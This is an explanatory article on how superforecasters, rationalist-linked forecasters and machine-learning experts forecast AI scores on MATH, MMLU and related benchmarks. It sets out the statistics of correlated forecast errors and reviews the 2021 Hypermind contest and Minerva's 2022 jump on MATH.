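# Shared errors in forecasts of AI benchmarks by superforecasters, rationalist-linked forecasters and machine-learning experts

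## The forecasters, the benchmarks and how a forecast is checked

Between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters, forecasters linked to the rationalist movement, and machine-learning experts predicted the scores AI systems would reach by particular dates on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Many of those dates have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with the actual scores. The three groups differ in training and habits of thought. If they all missed in the same direction, they may have shared an assumption that led to the error, or the results may have surprised everyone. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who the forecasters were, what the tests measured, and how to score a forecast against a result.

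### Three communities with shared members

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical tournaments in the 2010s, whose organisers gave the title to their top performers. The main example on AI is the group in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who answered the same questions as subject specialists.

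Rationalist-linked forecasters are active around the forum LessWrong, the effective altruism movement and the forecasting website Metaculus. One example is Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, once paid the group about $2,500 to forecast scores on a mathematics test.

Steinhardt is a machine-learning expert, meaning someone who does research in the field, with or without a forecasting record. He helped create two of the tests described below, commissioned the first large forecasting contest on them, and later published his own forecasts.

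People use these labels loosely. In 2022 Steinhardt called Eli Lifland, a rationalist-linked forecaster, a superforecaster. Lifland replied that he is not one in the official sense, though he thought some people now use the word for anyone with a good general record. Steinhardt (2023) defines the term in a footnote to *AI forecasting two years in* as a generalist forecaster with a strong prior track record, which would include Lifland.

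Forecasts from the same crowd on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, have been attributed to both superforecasters and experts. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, quoted the crowd's forecasts for June 2022 and called its members superforecasters. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared a new model with the crowd's forecast for June 2023 and called that forecast the "expert forecast", although a table caption in the same paper describes 73 "competitive human forecasters". Because both labels refer to one crowd, its underestimates of progress do not show that superforecasters and experts each made the same error.

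Some people were also connected to more than one forecasting effort. One commenter on Steinhardt's 2023 review had forecast both on Hypermind and in the 2022 tournament. Another tournament participant, whom Steinhardt quotes, had read his blog, seen how far the Hypermind crowd fell short, and taken it as a warning not to underestimate progress again. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 421 people who had predicted AI progress for 2025, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Of the 421, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI. It's hard to say whether the sample represents machine-learning experts or the rationalist-linked scene, but it probably includes some of each.

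Three groups that agree provide three separate pieces of evidence only if each reached its forecast independently. If the groups share members or read the same blog posts, some of their agreement is the same opinion counted more than once. Statisticians can measure this through error correlation, the degree to which two groups' errors rise and fall together.

### The tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, on which researchers compare AI systems. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and kept 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. There are no options to choose from, so a system has to produce the answer itself. A problem in the style of MATH would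 be:

*Two fair six-sided dice are rolled. What is the probability that the product of the two numbers is a multiple of 6?*

The quick way is to count the rolls whose product is not divisible by 6. The product is odd when both dice are odd (9 of the 36 rolls), and it is not divisible by 3 when neither die shows 3 or 6 (16 rolls). Four rolls are in both groups, so 21 rolls fail and 15 succeed, which gives a probability of 5/12. Each step is easy, but a solver has to find the method, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The program that marks the test checks only the final answer.

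Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students an hour each to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The best AI system at the time scored 6.9% on the full test.

Hendrycks and colleagues came close to making a forecast in the paper. They calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising with model size at the observed rate. They concluded that large gains would probably have to come from new algorithms. Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a Google model with 5.4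 × 10^11 parameters.

The benchmark's creators argued that size alone would not solve MATH, and that argument held up rather well, even though their figure of 10^35 parameters now looks far-fetched. PaLM, the general-purpose model from which Google built Minerva, has the same number of parameters as Minerva but scored only 8.8%. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%. Drawing 64 solutions to each problem and keeping the most common answer raised it to Minerva's final score. Almost nobody had expected methods other than increasing size to arrive so soon or to be so ordinary.

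MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests breadth of knowledge with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and physics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, taking many of the questions from practice papers for real exams. Random guessing would score about 25%, and untrained crowdworkers scored 34.5%. The usual figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate that combines the 95th-percentile scores of real exam-takers with educated guesses for subjects where no such score was available.

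The 2022 tournament also asked about QuALITY, a reading test that has had far less public attention. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read whole stories and articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and write multiple-choice questions about them. Other annotators then tried each question with only 45 seconds' access to the text. If most of them failed, the question went into a hard subset, which held about half of the 6,737 questions. The best system Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4% on the full set, compared with 93.5% for people with time to read.

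The International Mathematical Olympiad is a live contest in which school students get six problems over two days, and graders award up to seven points for each written solution. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. Forecasters mostly predicted *when* an AI would reach that standard, so their errors are measured in years rather than percentage points. A Google model has since achieved a gold-medal-equivalent score, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

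### The record scores

Forecasters on MATH and MMLU were usually predicting the state of the art, the best score any system had credibly reached by a given date. That score depends a good deal on which testing methods count. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports 90.04% on MMLU, the first score above the estimated score of human experts, using a procedure that samples many answers and takes the consensus where there is one. With a plain prompt containing five worked examples, the same model got 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives for GPT-4 with five examples.

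On MATH, the rules could determine whether a forecast was too high or too low. Steinhardt settled his June 2023 question at 69.6%, the score of a version of GPT-4 with extra training. The researchers behind that version also had a method that scored about ten points higher, but it used training data that the rules excluded. By August, GPT-4 had reached 84.3% using a tool that runs computer code. When a commenter under Steinhardt's review asked whether this counted, the reply was that it did not, because a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand candidates until one works. A forecast of 75% for mid-2023 was therefore too high under the contest's rules, but would have looked too low a few weeks later under looser ones.

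The later scores come from OpenAI. Its o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 94.8% on MATH in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and the company wrote that the test no longer separated the best models. The last figures in the table come from *simple-evals*, a public collection of results that OpenAI stopped updating in July 2025.

| Date | Test | Record | System | Source |
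|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | MMLU | 48.9% | UnifiedQA | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| March 2021 | MATH | 6.9% | GPT-2 with extra mathematics training | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Late 2021 | MMLU | 60.0% | Gopher | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| March 2022 | MMLU | 67.6% | Chinchilla | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| June 2022 | MATH | 50.3% | Minerva | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
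| Just before GPT-4 | MMLU | 75.2% | Flan-PaLM | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| March 2023 | MMLU | 86.4% | GPT-4 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| June 2023 | MATH | 69.6% | GPT-4 with extra training | Steinhardt |
| December 2023 | MMLU | 90.0% | Gemini Ultra | *Gemini* |
| September 2024 | MATH | 94.8% | o1 | OpenAI, o1 announcement |
| September 2024 | MMLU | 92.3% | o1-preview | OpenAI, o1 announcement |
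| By July 2025 | MATH | 98.2% | o4-mini | OpenAI, results collection |
| By July 2025 | MMLU | 93.3% | o3 | OpenAI, results collection |

Accounts that start MMLU at 44% use the score of GPT-3, which had no special training in answering questions and did worse than UnifiedQA, which had some. The 92.3% score may belong to the full o1 model, since OpenAI's two documents differ on which version scored higher. From o1 onwards, OpenAI used a 500-problem version of MATH.

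Scores on MMLU rose in steps of roughly 8 to 11 points until they neared the expert estimate, while the score on MATH jumped 43 points with a single paper. A forecaster who missed on MMLU had misjudged the pace of a fairly steady climb, but a miss on MATH in 2022 could be due to that one jump.

Researchers turned to harder tests, first AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and then Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which the strongest models have since largely solved as well. Newer tests include RiemannBench and *MathNet* (2026). The models in Google DeepMind's comparison for Gemini 4 score between about 66% and 76% on RiemannBench. *MathNet* has 30,676 olympiad-level problems, and the best model tested on it, which is now old, got 78.4%.

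### Marking a forecast

Suppose that in January a forecaster called Ana predicts what the record score on a test will be at the end of December. She draws a bell curve over the possible scores. The median is 40%, meaning she thinks the result is as likely to fall above 40% as below. Her 90% credible interval, the range she believes has a nine-in-ten chance of containing the result, runs from 25% to 55%.

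In December, the record is 52%. Ana's signed error is the outcome minus her median, or +12 points, and the plus sign means that she underestimated progress. Her outcome percentile, the share of her curve that lies below the result, is about 91. The result is high for her forecast but within the range she allowed for.

Two of Ana's colleagues, Ben and Carla, give the same median as she does, so all three have a signed error of +12 and would get the same score if only their medians were checked. Ben is confident and gives an interval from 35% to 45%, while Carla is very unsure and gives 10% to 70%. Ben's outcome percentile is above 99.99, which means he had all but ruled out a result that high. Carla gave a result at least that high about a one in four chance, so her outcome percentile is about 75.

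However, Carla's caution led her to spread her probability so thinly that she gave slightly less than Ana to a result within half a point of 52%. Ana gave it about 1.8%, and Ben about 0.005%. Contests that reward forecasters for the probability they placed near the truth would rank Ana first, Carla just behind her and Ben far below both.

A single result at a high percentile of a forecast is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a result above the 90th percentile one time in ten. A long run of such results would be stronger evidence, provided the questions did not all depend on the same event. In Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023, the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both of which are unremarkable.

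Test scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits the signed error of a forecast that is too low. A forecast of 13% can be up to 87 points too low, and a forecast of 92% at most 8. Forecasters who started late, when scores were already high, will therefore tend to have smaller errors in percentage points, whether or not they understood more.

The date of a forecast matters just as much. In December 2021, Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users what the record would be at the start of 2025, and 76 people took part. The question resolved at 94.8%, and its page shows a community forecast of 95%. But the 95% is apparently the forecast from when the question closed, more than three months after OpenAI had published the 94.8% result.

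## What correlated errors can show in theory

Suppose three groups forecast the record score on a benchmark at the end of the year. Their medians are 34%, 38% and 42%, and the record turns out to be 52%, so they were too low by 18, 14 and 10 points. A false belief shared by all three groups would explain these errors, but so would an advance that no sensible forecaster would have predicted. Asking a fourth group would not help much in telling these explanations apart.

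### The parts of an error

A simple model treats a group's signed error on a question as a sum of four parts:

signed error = shared bias + surprise + own bias + noise

Shared bias is the same for every group on every question. If every group underestimates progress by 5 points on average, the shared bias is +5. Surprise affects every group equally but varies from question to question, and it averages out to zero over many separate questions. A large surprise is called a common shock. A group's own bias is one that the other groups don't share, as when machine-learning experts tend to forecast 3 points higher than everyone else. Noise is the remaining error, including the effects of misread rules and of which people happened to answer.

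A single question isn't enough to identify the sources of error. In the example, the average error of +14 could be all surprise, all shared bias, or a mix, such as 5 points of one and 9 of the other. The spread around the average could be individual bias or noise.

Economists have long had the same problem, because professional forecasters tend to miss the same turns in the economy. *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data* (Davies and Lahiri, 1995) uses the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters from July 1976 to May 1992 to separate errors due to unforecastable shocks to the whole economy from errors peculiar to individual forecasters. The shocks correspond to surprise in the model above, and the individual errors correspond roughly to own bias and noise. The data vary by forecaster, target year and how far ahead the forecast was made. Timing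 matters for benchmarks too, because a group that forecasts a score six months after another may already have seen part of the surprise.

If surprises have a standard deviation of 12 points and noise has one of 6, then, ignoring each group's own bias, the average error across *n* groups and *Q* separate questions has a standard error of √((144 + 36/*n*)/*Q*). Three groups on four questions give a standard error of 6.2 points, so an average error of +5 could easily be luck. Thirty groups on the same four questions still give 6.0, because every group faces the same surprises and extra groups reduce only the noise. Sixteen questions with the original three groups give 3.1. With three groups, it takes 25 questions before a shared bias of 5 points is two standard errors from zero.

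Comparing groups with one another is easier. Subtracting one group's error from another's on the same question cancels the shared bias and the surprise, leaving only the difference in the groups' own biases and noise. With the same numbers, the average difference between two groups over four questions has a standard error of 4.2 points. A small study may therefore show that experts did better than superforecasters without showing whether the two groups shared a bias.

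The model has two weaknesses. First, an average across groups can look like a shared bias when only one group is biased. If one group's forecasts are 15 points too low on average and two other groups' are exactly right, the overall average is 5 points too low, even though the groups share no bias. A shared bias requires every group's average error to be in the same direction. Second, scores can't exceed 100%, which compresses errors near the top of the scale. One remedy is to measure errors in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%.

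### The effective number of groups

To work out how much evidence correlated groups provide, suppose each of *n* groups has errors with variance *v*, and any two groups' errors have correlation *r*. The sum of the *n* errors then has *n* variance terms, each equal to *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to *rv*. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

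The average of *k* fully independent groups would have variance *v*/*k*. The two are equal when

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This *k* is the effective number of groups. For three groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. The earlier example has this correlation because surprise makes up 144 of the 180 units of variance in each group's error.

| Error correlation | Three groups count as | Ten groups count as | Limit for any number of groups |
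|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) presented the result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) looked for the intuition behind it and concluded that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. At a correlation of 0.8, a fourth group adds about 0.02 of an independent group.

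Ignoring the correlation makes people too sure of the result. In the three-group case, the true standard error of the average is about 1.6 times the one that assumes independence. This kind of mistake can make good forecasters look irrational. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, tested a panel of professional forecasters and did not reject rationality, although most earlier studies had. They gave several reasons for the difference, including better data, forecasters who were paid to be accurate, and a method that allowed for errors correlated across forecasters and so did not count one bad year as many separate failures.

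The formula assumes that all the groups are equally noisy and equally correlated, which is unlikely to be exactly true of superforecasters, rationalist-linked forecasters and machine-learning experts. It also leaves out shared bias, because an error that is the same on every question doesn't affect the correlation. If three groups' forecasts are each 10 points too low on average, with independent noise around that figure and no surprises, their error correlation is zero and the formula counts them as three independent groups, even though they all share the same 10-point bias.

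Averaging their forecasts would not help either, since the average of three forecasts that are each 10 points too low is also 10 points too low. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improved the accuracy of forecasts from geopolitical tournaments almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias.

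### Why good forecasters make the same errors

Forecasters can reason well and still have highly correlated errors. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Suppose they all see the first toss. They say 0 if it is tails and 0.5 if it is heads. After heads, the second toss makes them all wrong by 0.5 in the same direction. Their errors are identical in every round and therefore perfectly correlated, although nobody could have forecast better from the first toss alone.

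If two well-calibrated forecasters have identical information and use all of it, they must arrive at the same distribution of possible benchmark scores, so their medians and errors are also the same.

Now suppose the forecasters all wrongly believe that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After a first head they say 0.6, and their errors are again identical, so the correlation is still perfect. Only the average error differs, at zero for forecasters who know the coin is fair and −0.05 for those who don't, because they expect two heads too often. An observer would need about 200 rounds for an average that small to be two standard errors from zero. Adding a thousand more people with the same false belief would not reduce the number of rounds needed.

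Forecasters can also share a mistake on a single question. Satopää and colleagues describe someone who hears the result of an unrelated coin toss and mistakes it for one of the two that count. That person's forecasts then vary for an irrelevant reason, which is noise. If every group hears about the same irrelevant toss, their forecasts move together. A popular blog post that is wrong about one benchmark could have that effect. In the four-part model, this mistake would fall under the surprise term even though the outcome itself was not surprising, so that term covers anything all the groups missed on that question.

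Groups rarely have exactly the same information. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share some of it. In a simple case, two groups share most of what they know, but each also knows one thing the other doesn't. Each group's error then comes only from what the other group alone knows and what neither knows. If the part unknown to both has four times the variance of each private part, the error correlation is 0.8. Both groups are calibrated, and neither holds a false assumption. Their errors are correlated because both lack some of the same information, which may have been unavoidable.

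Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, studied why experts agree. They collected earlier results in which the correlation between experts' judgements ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The correlation was 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who each used the same five facts to predict the number of pages sold in a year. These are correlations between judgements, not between errors, and good judgements will agree partly because they are all near the truth. Broomell and Budescu found that this explains only some of the agreement.

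In Broomell and Budescu's model, an expert's judgement is a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, called cues, plus random error. Experts may weight the cues differently, but real-life cues tend to move together, and when they do, the weights hardly affect the correlation between experts' judgements. For example, there might be eight cues, each correlated at 0.5 with the others, and two experts whose random error has a ninth of the variance of their weighted average. If the two experts rank the cues by importance in unrelated orders, the formula still gives a correlation of 0.87 between their judgements. If they rank the cues in the same order, the correlation rises only to 0.90.

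In a small test, Broomell and Budescu applied the model to 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts, who valued players from a few statistics without knowing the players' names. The model closely predicted the correlation between the experts' valuations. It predicted 0.92 for the group whose statistics were most strongly correlated, where the actual figure was 0.88, and 0.60 for the group with the least correlated statistics, where the actual figure was 0.61.

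For AI benchmarks, the obvious cues are past scores, model size and spending on computing. These had mostly been rising together, so a superforecaster and a professor could disagree about which one drives progress and still give similar forecasts. But the model assumes that every expert has every cue, and a researcher who has seen an unpublished result has a cue the others lack. If such forecasters still made the same errors as everyone else, that would be more interesting than agreement among people who had read the same papers.

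### Measuring bias in real forecasts

Satopää and colleagues defined bias, information and noise as quantities they could estimate. In their model, an event happens if all the evidence for and against it, including evidence that does not exist yet, adds up to more than zero. A forecaster has an imperfect reading of this total. Bias is how far the reading is too high or too low on average. Information is how closely the reading follows the true total, from 0 for no information to 1 for omniscience. Noise is the variation in the reading that is unrelated to the total.

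They consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event. Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, and nobody will know whether that figure was wrong because of bias or noise, or was reasonable. Bias and noise can be separated when there are forecasts of many events. Satopää and colleagues used Good Judgment Project data from 2011 to 2015, with 87 to 191 questions in each comparison. They recoded each question so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

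Most groups overestimated the chance of change. The estimates for untrained individuals imply an average forecast of about 38% for changes that happened about 19% of the time. Part of that gap is noise, which pushes forecasts of unlikely events upwards. The corresponding figures for superforecasters are about 21% and 20%, and their estimated bias was indistinguishable from zero.

So a bias can be common to most groups of forecasters and still be largely absent from the best one. Ordinary forecasters in this tournament predicted too much change, so if forecasters expected too little progress from AI, a general human reluctance to predict change is not an obvious explanation. Applying the result directly to AI forecasts would be a stretch, however, because the analysis left out questions that were open for more than 180 days, and its main results come from forecasts made 30 days before the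 answer was known.

### Counting the misses

Counting how often forecasts were too low can overstate the evidence for a shared bias if we treat correlated errors as independent. Suppose three groups each answer four questions and all twelve forecasts turn out too low. A calibrated median is as likely to be too low as too high, so if the errors were independent, the chance that all twelve would be too low is (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096.

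But if the groups always move together, there are only four tosses, one per question, and the chance is 1/16. If a single cause also drives all four questions, there is only one toss, and the chance is 1/2.

The last column of the table shows how much the evidence weakens. It gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the twelve misses are if the forecasters share a bias that makes each toss come out "too low" 90% of the time than if they are calibrated.

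| How the errors arise | Independent tosses | Chance of twelve misses without bias | Likelihood ratio for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error is independent | 12 | 1/4,096 | about 1,157 |
| The groups always move together | 4 | 1/16 | about 10 |
| One cause drives every error | 1 | 1/2 | 1.8 |

The same twelve misses can be close to proof or almost no evidence at all. Even these chances are too small if a run of forecasts that were all too high would have seemed equally striking. Allowing for both directions doubles them. If the errors have a single cause, the chance becomes 1, because the forecasts were bound to miss on the same side.

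Real cases fall between the rows. Broomell and Budescu argue that perfectly correlated experts and completely uncorrelated experts are both very rare. But for forecasts of MATH and MMLU, independence across all twelve errors is clearly the least realistic assumption, because the groups overlapped and the same few language models set the records on both tests.

### Telling a shared bias from a common shock

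The best evidence for a shared bias would be errors in the same direction on many questions with separate causes. The Good Judgment Project came close to having such a set of questions. They covered bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola, and Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between forecasts on different events. They warn that related questions reduce the effective number of questions. By the same formula used for groups, four questions whose surprises have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 separate ones. In June 2022 one paper, on Minerva, settled the MATH result, so any number of forecasters missing it would still be evidence from a single event.

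The apparent pattern of errors also depends on who picked the questions and when. Suppose forecasters answer ten independent questions, and each forecast is as likely to be too low as too high. There is an 83% chance that at least four forecasts will be too low, so a writer who looks back for four underestimates will usually find them. A fair test uses every question in a set chosen before the answers were known. Forecasts of dates have another selection problem, because only events that have already happened have a date to compare with the forecast.

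Tail coverage, meaning how often results land in the outer parts of a forecast distribution, gives information that the medians don't. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster, who leaves some room for shocks, has only about a 1.4% chance of seeing two or more results above the 95th percentile. If one cause drives all four questions, that chance can rise to 5%, so related questions weaken this test too. The lower tail needs checking as well, because results that keep landing above the range and never below it point to a bias, while results outside it on both sides suggest overconfidence, which Satopää and colleagues count as noise.

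Finally, a simple rule available at the time might have avoided the miss. If extending a recent trend would have given the right answer, the result was at least partly foreseeable, and the groups must have had some common reason for setting the trend aside. This test can be useful even with few questions, but it is easy to misuse, because anyone who already knows the result can find a rule that fits it. For MATH, the obvious rules in 2021 would have predicted poorly. The test was new, with a record of 6.9%, and its creators' published extrapolation from model size implied much slower progress than followed. A rule chosen in hindsight, such as multiplying the last record by seven each year, would have come within about two percentage points of Minerva's score in June 2022 but predicted an impossible 352% for June 2023.

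## A commissioned contest on MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, when the record on MATH was 6.9%, Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Forecasters could enter until the end of September, and they predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers and published all four of the first year's results, so these forecasts were not selected afterwards for being wrong.

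### How the contest worked

Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two test computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can label small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it, so the score measures robustness more than ordinary skill.

According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), 60 to 70 people took part. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $80 per person, an average of $20 for each year's question. Most of the money went to the longer-range forecasts, so the first-year questions, for June 2022, carried only about $500 each, or roughly $8 per person.

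The prize pool was fixed, so anyone who explained a good forecast to the others was helping them win the money. Lifland, who took part, complained at the time that the question pages had very little discussion. The crowd's forecast therefore combined numbers from people who had little chance to hear one another's arguments.

The participants were also not superforecasters in the official sense. Steinhardt later wrote that the group might otherwise have used Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournaments where the term "superforecaster" originated. In hindsight, he thought the forecasters either were not especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried very hard.

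The tool for entering forecasts capped the standard deviation on some questions, so a forecaster who was very unsure couldn't draw a wide enough curve. In his notes on MMLU, Lifland wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" The tool also didn't allow curves with two humps, which a forecaster who expected either slow progress or a sudden jump would have needed.

### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Result | Signed error |
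|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Three of the four forecasts were too low, which means little by itself because a fair coin gives at least three heads in four tosses 31% of the time. The average signed error was +11.6 points, but only +3.0 without MATH.

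The sizes of the errors are more informative. The MATH and MMLU results landed above the crowd's 90% credible intervals. The two vision results also fell somewhat in the tails of the forecasts, but the crowd had given those scores more than a negligible probability. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have only about a 1.4% chance of seeing at least two results above its 90% intervals. MATH and MMLU are not independent, so the true chance is higher.

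On adversarial CIFAR-10, the crowd expected more progress than there was. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI systems were becoming capable faster than they were becoming safe. One result is weak evidence for that, but it does count against the idea that the crowd underestimated AI progress in general. Both large errors were about language models, so the crowd may have tended to underestimate language models in particular, though it's hard to be confident with only two vision tests for comparison.

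The cap on the standard deviation could explain the MMLU miss but not the MATH one. If the crowd's forecasts were bell curves centred on the figures in the table, the MMLU curve would have needed a standard deviation of at least 6.3 points to include the result in a 90% interval, which is a reasonable amount of uncertainty. The MATH curve would have needed at least 22.9 points, and a curve that wide puts a 29% chance on scores below zero. Lifland came to a similar view of his own forecasts. He thought a better tool would have had a 40% chance of bringing the MMLU result inside his interval, but only about a 10% chance for MATH.

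The MMLU miss is less famous than the MATH one, but it is clearer in one way, because it can't be blamed on an unlucky date. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) shows that DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% on MMLU on December 8, 2021, only ten weeks after entries to the contest closed. That was already above the crowd's forecast for June 2022. Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March, three months before the deadline.

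### Forecasters outside the crowd

Small prizes, a crude forecasting tool and the wrong participants could plausibly explain the Hypermind crowd's errors, but not why other forecasters without those problems did no better.

Samotsvety is the best example. Steinhardt paid the group a high hourly rate and had it use a tool that didn't restrict the shape of the forecast. Samotsvety gave roughly a one in four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026, a score Google reached in 2022. The group's median for 2026 must therefore have been below 50.3%, while the Hypermind crowd forecast 52% for June 2025. Samotsvety apparently expected less progress than the crowd did, even with an extra year.

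On his blog in 2021, Lifland also predicted slower progress than the crowd did on both MATH and MMLU. He doubted the crowd's MATH forecast for 2025 because the problems seemed so hard. Steinhardt wrote in his 2022 review that the MATH result was even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the crowd, but he showed Lifland's chart for a different question. Lifland posted the correct chart, called it "not really more flattering" and said his prediction had been "quite poor".

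Steinhardt had been surprised in the same direction. When the crowd's forecasts came in, he wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that got more than half of the MATH problems right, and he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have reached 50% by 2025. The crowd's forecasts implied about 80% by 2028, which he called "wild". He still assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and raised his expectations for the next four years. Lifland thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a contest that anyone could enter.

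A crowd of general forecasters, two rationalist-linked sources and a machine-learning expert all underestimated progress on MATH, and the crowd was the least wrong. This is the clearest case in the contest of different communities making an error in the same direction, but it involves one benchmark and mostly one event. The forecasters also weren't independent, since Lifland had seen the crowd's numbers and Steinhardt's reaction to them before he published his own forecast.

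### What other researchers expected

Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd, because he had expected less progress than the crowd and believed that he generally expected more than most researchers. He described his expectations as "somewhat more aggressive" than theirs, while some of his students said "much more".

Only the first step is on record. *AI forecasting one year in* presents the second as an impression, supported by an anecdote that when the group released MATH, at least one person said the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt acknowledged that there were no preregistered predictions to check. Cotra, in *Language models surprised us* (2023), reported finding no similar advance predictions from other machine-learning researchers.

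In July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's Olympiad problems. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Wei also recalled being asked in 2021, as a doctoral student of Steinhardt's, to forecast the MATH record for July 2025. Wei had predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The record had reached 94.8% by September 2024, so the forecast was at least 64.8 percentage points too low.

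Wei's story only partly supports Steinhardt's argument. People are more likely to retell a forecast that turned out badly wrong, and this one came from Steinhardt's own research group. If Wei thought everyone else was too optimistic, the others had presumably given higher numbers, and some of them may also have been researchers.

Outside Berkeley, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, that people often believed quantitative reasoning problems would require significant advances in model design and training, access to outside tools, or possibly "a more profound paradigm shift". A company announcing a breakthrough has a reason to stress how hard everyone thought it was, but this account agrees with what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about MATH in 2021. Steinhardt co-wrote that 2021 paper, so it isn't independent of his own opinion.

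The team that built Minerva is an obvious counterexample. Its members were machine-learning researchers who must have thought the problem was worth a very expensive attempt, and they learned the answer at some point before June 30. A survey of the whole field in May 2022, for example, would have mixed their knowledge with everyone else's guesses.

Steinhardt later became less sure of the argument. In his 2023 review, he said the expert "forecasts" he had meant came from informal hallway conversations, and he was more optimistic about experts who had to write down numbers and had some incentive to be right. The tournament forecasts in the next section give this view some support. It is fair to conclude only that some well-informed researchers in 2021 expected very little progress on MATH, since nobody knows what the median researcher would have said.

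### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva's methods were ordinary, but a year earlier, in 2021, the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues had given readers reason to think one of them would not help. When models wrote out a solution before answering, their scores went down.

Google's team made Minerva by training PaLM further on text from a dataset of 38.5 billion tokens. They cleaned the web pages without removing the formulas, which standard cleaning often strips out. They also showed the model four solved problems before each new one, so that it would write its own solution step by step. Voting among the 64 attempts helped because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong answers usually differ from one another.

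Lewkowycz and colleagues reported that a version of Minerva with about 8 billion parameters, a twentieth of the size of GPT-3, scored 14.1% with a single attempt per problem and 25.4% with voting. Both figures are above the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. Forecasters therefore needed to foresee only better data and better prompting, not an enormous model, to expect a higher score.

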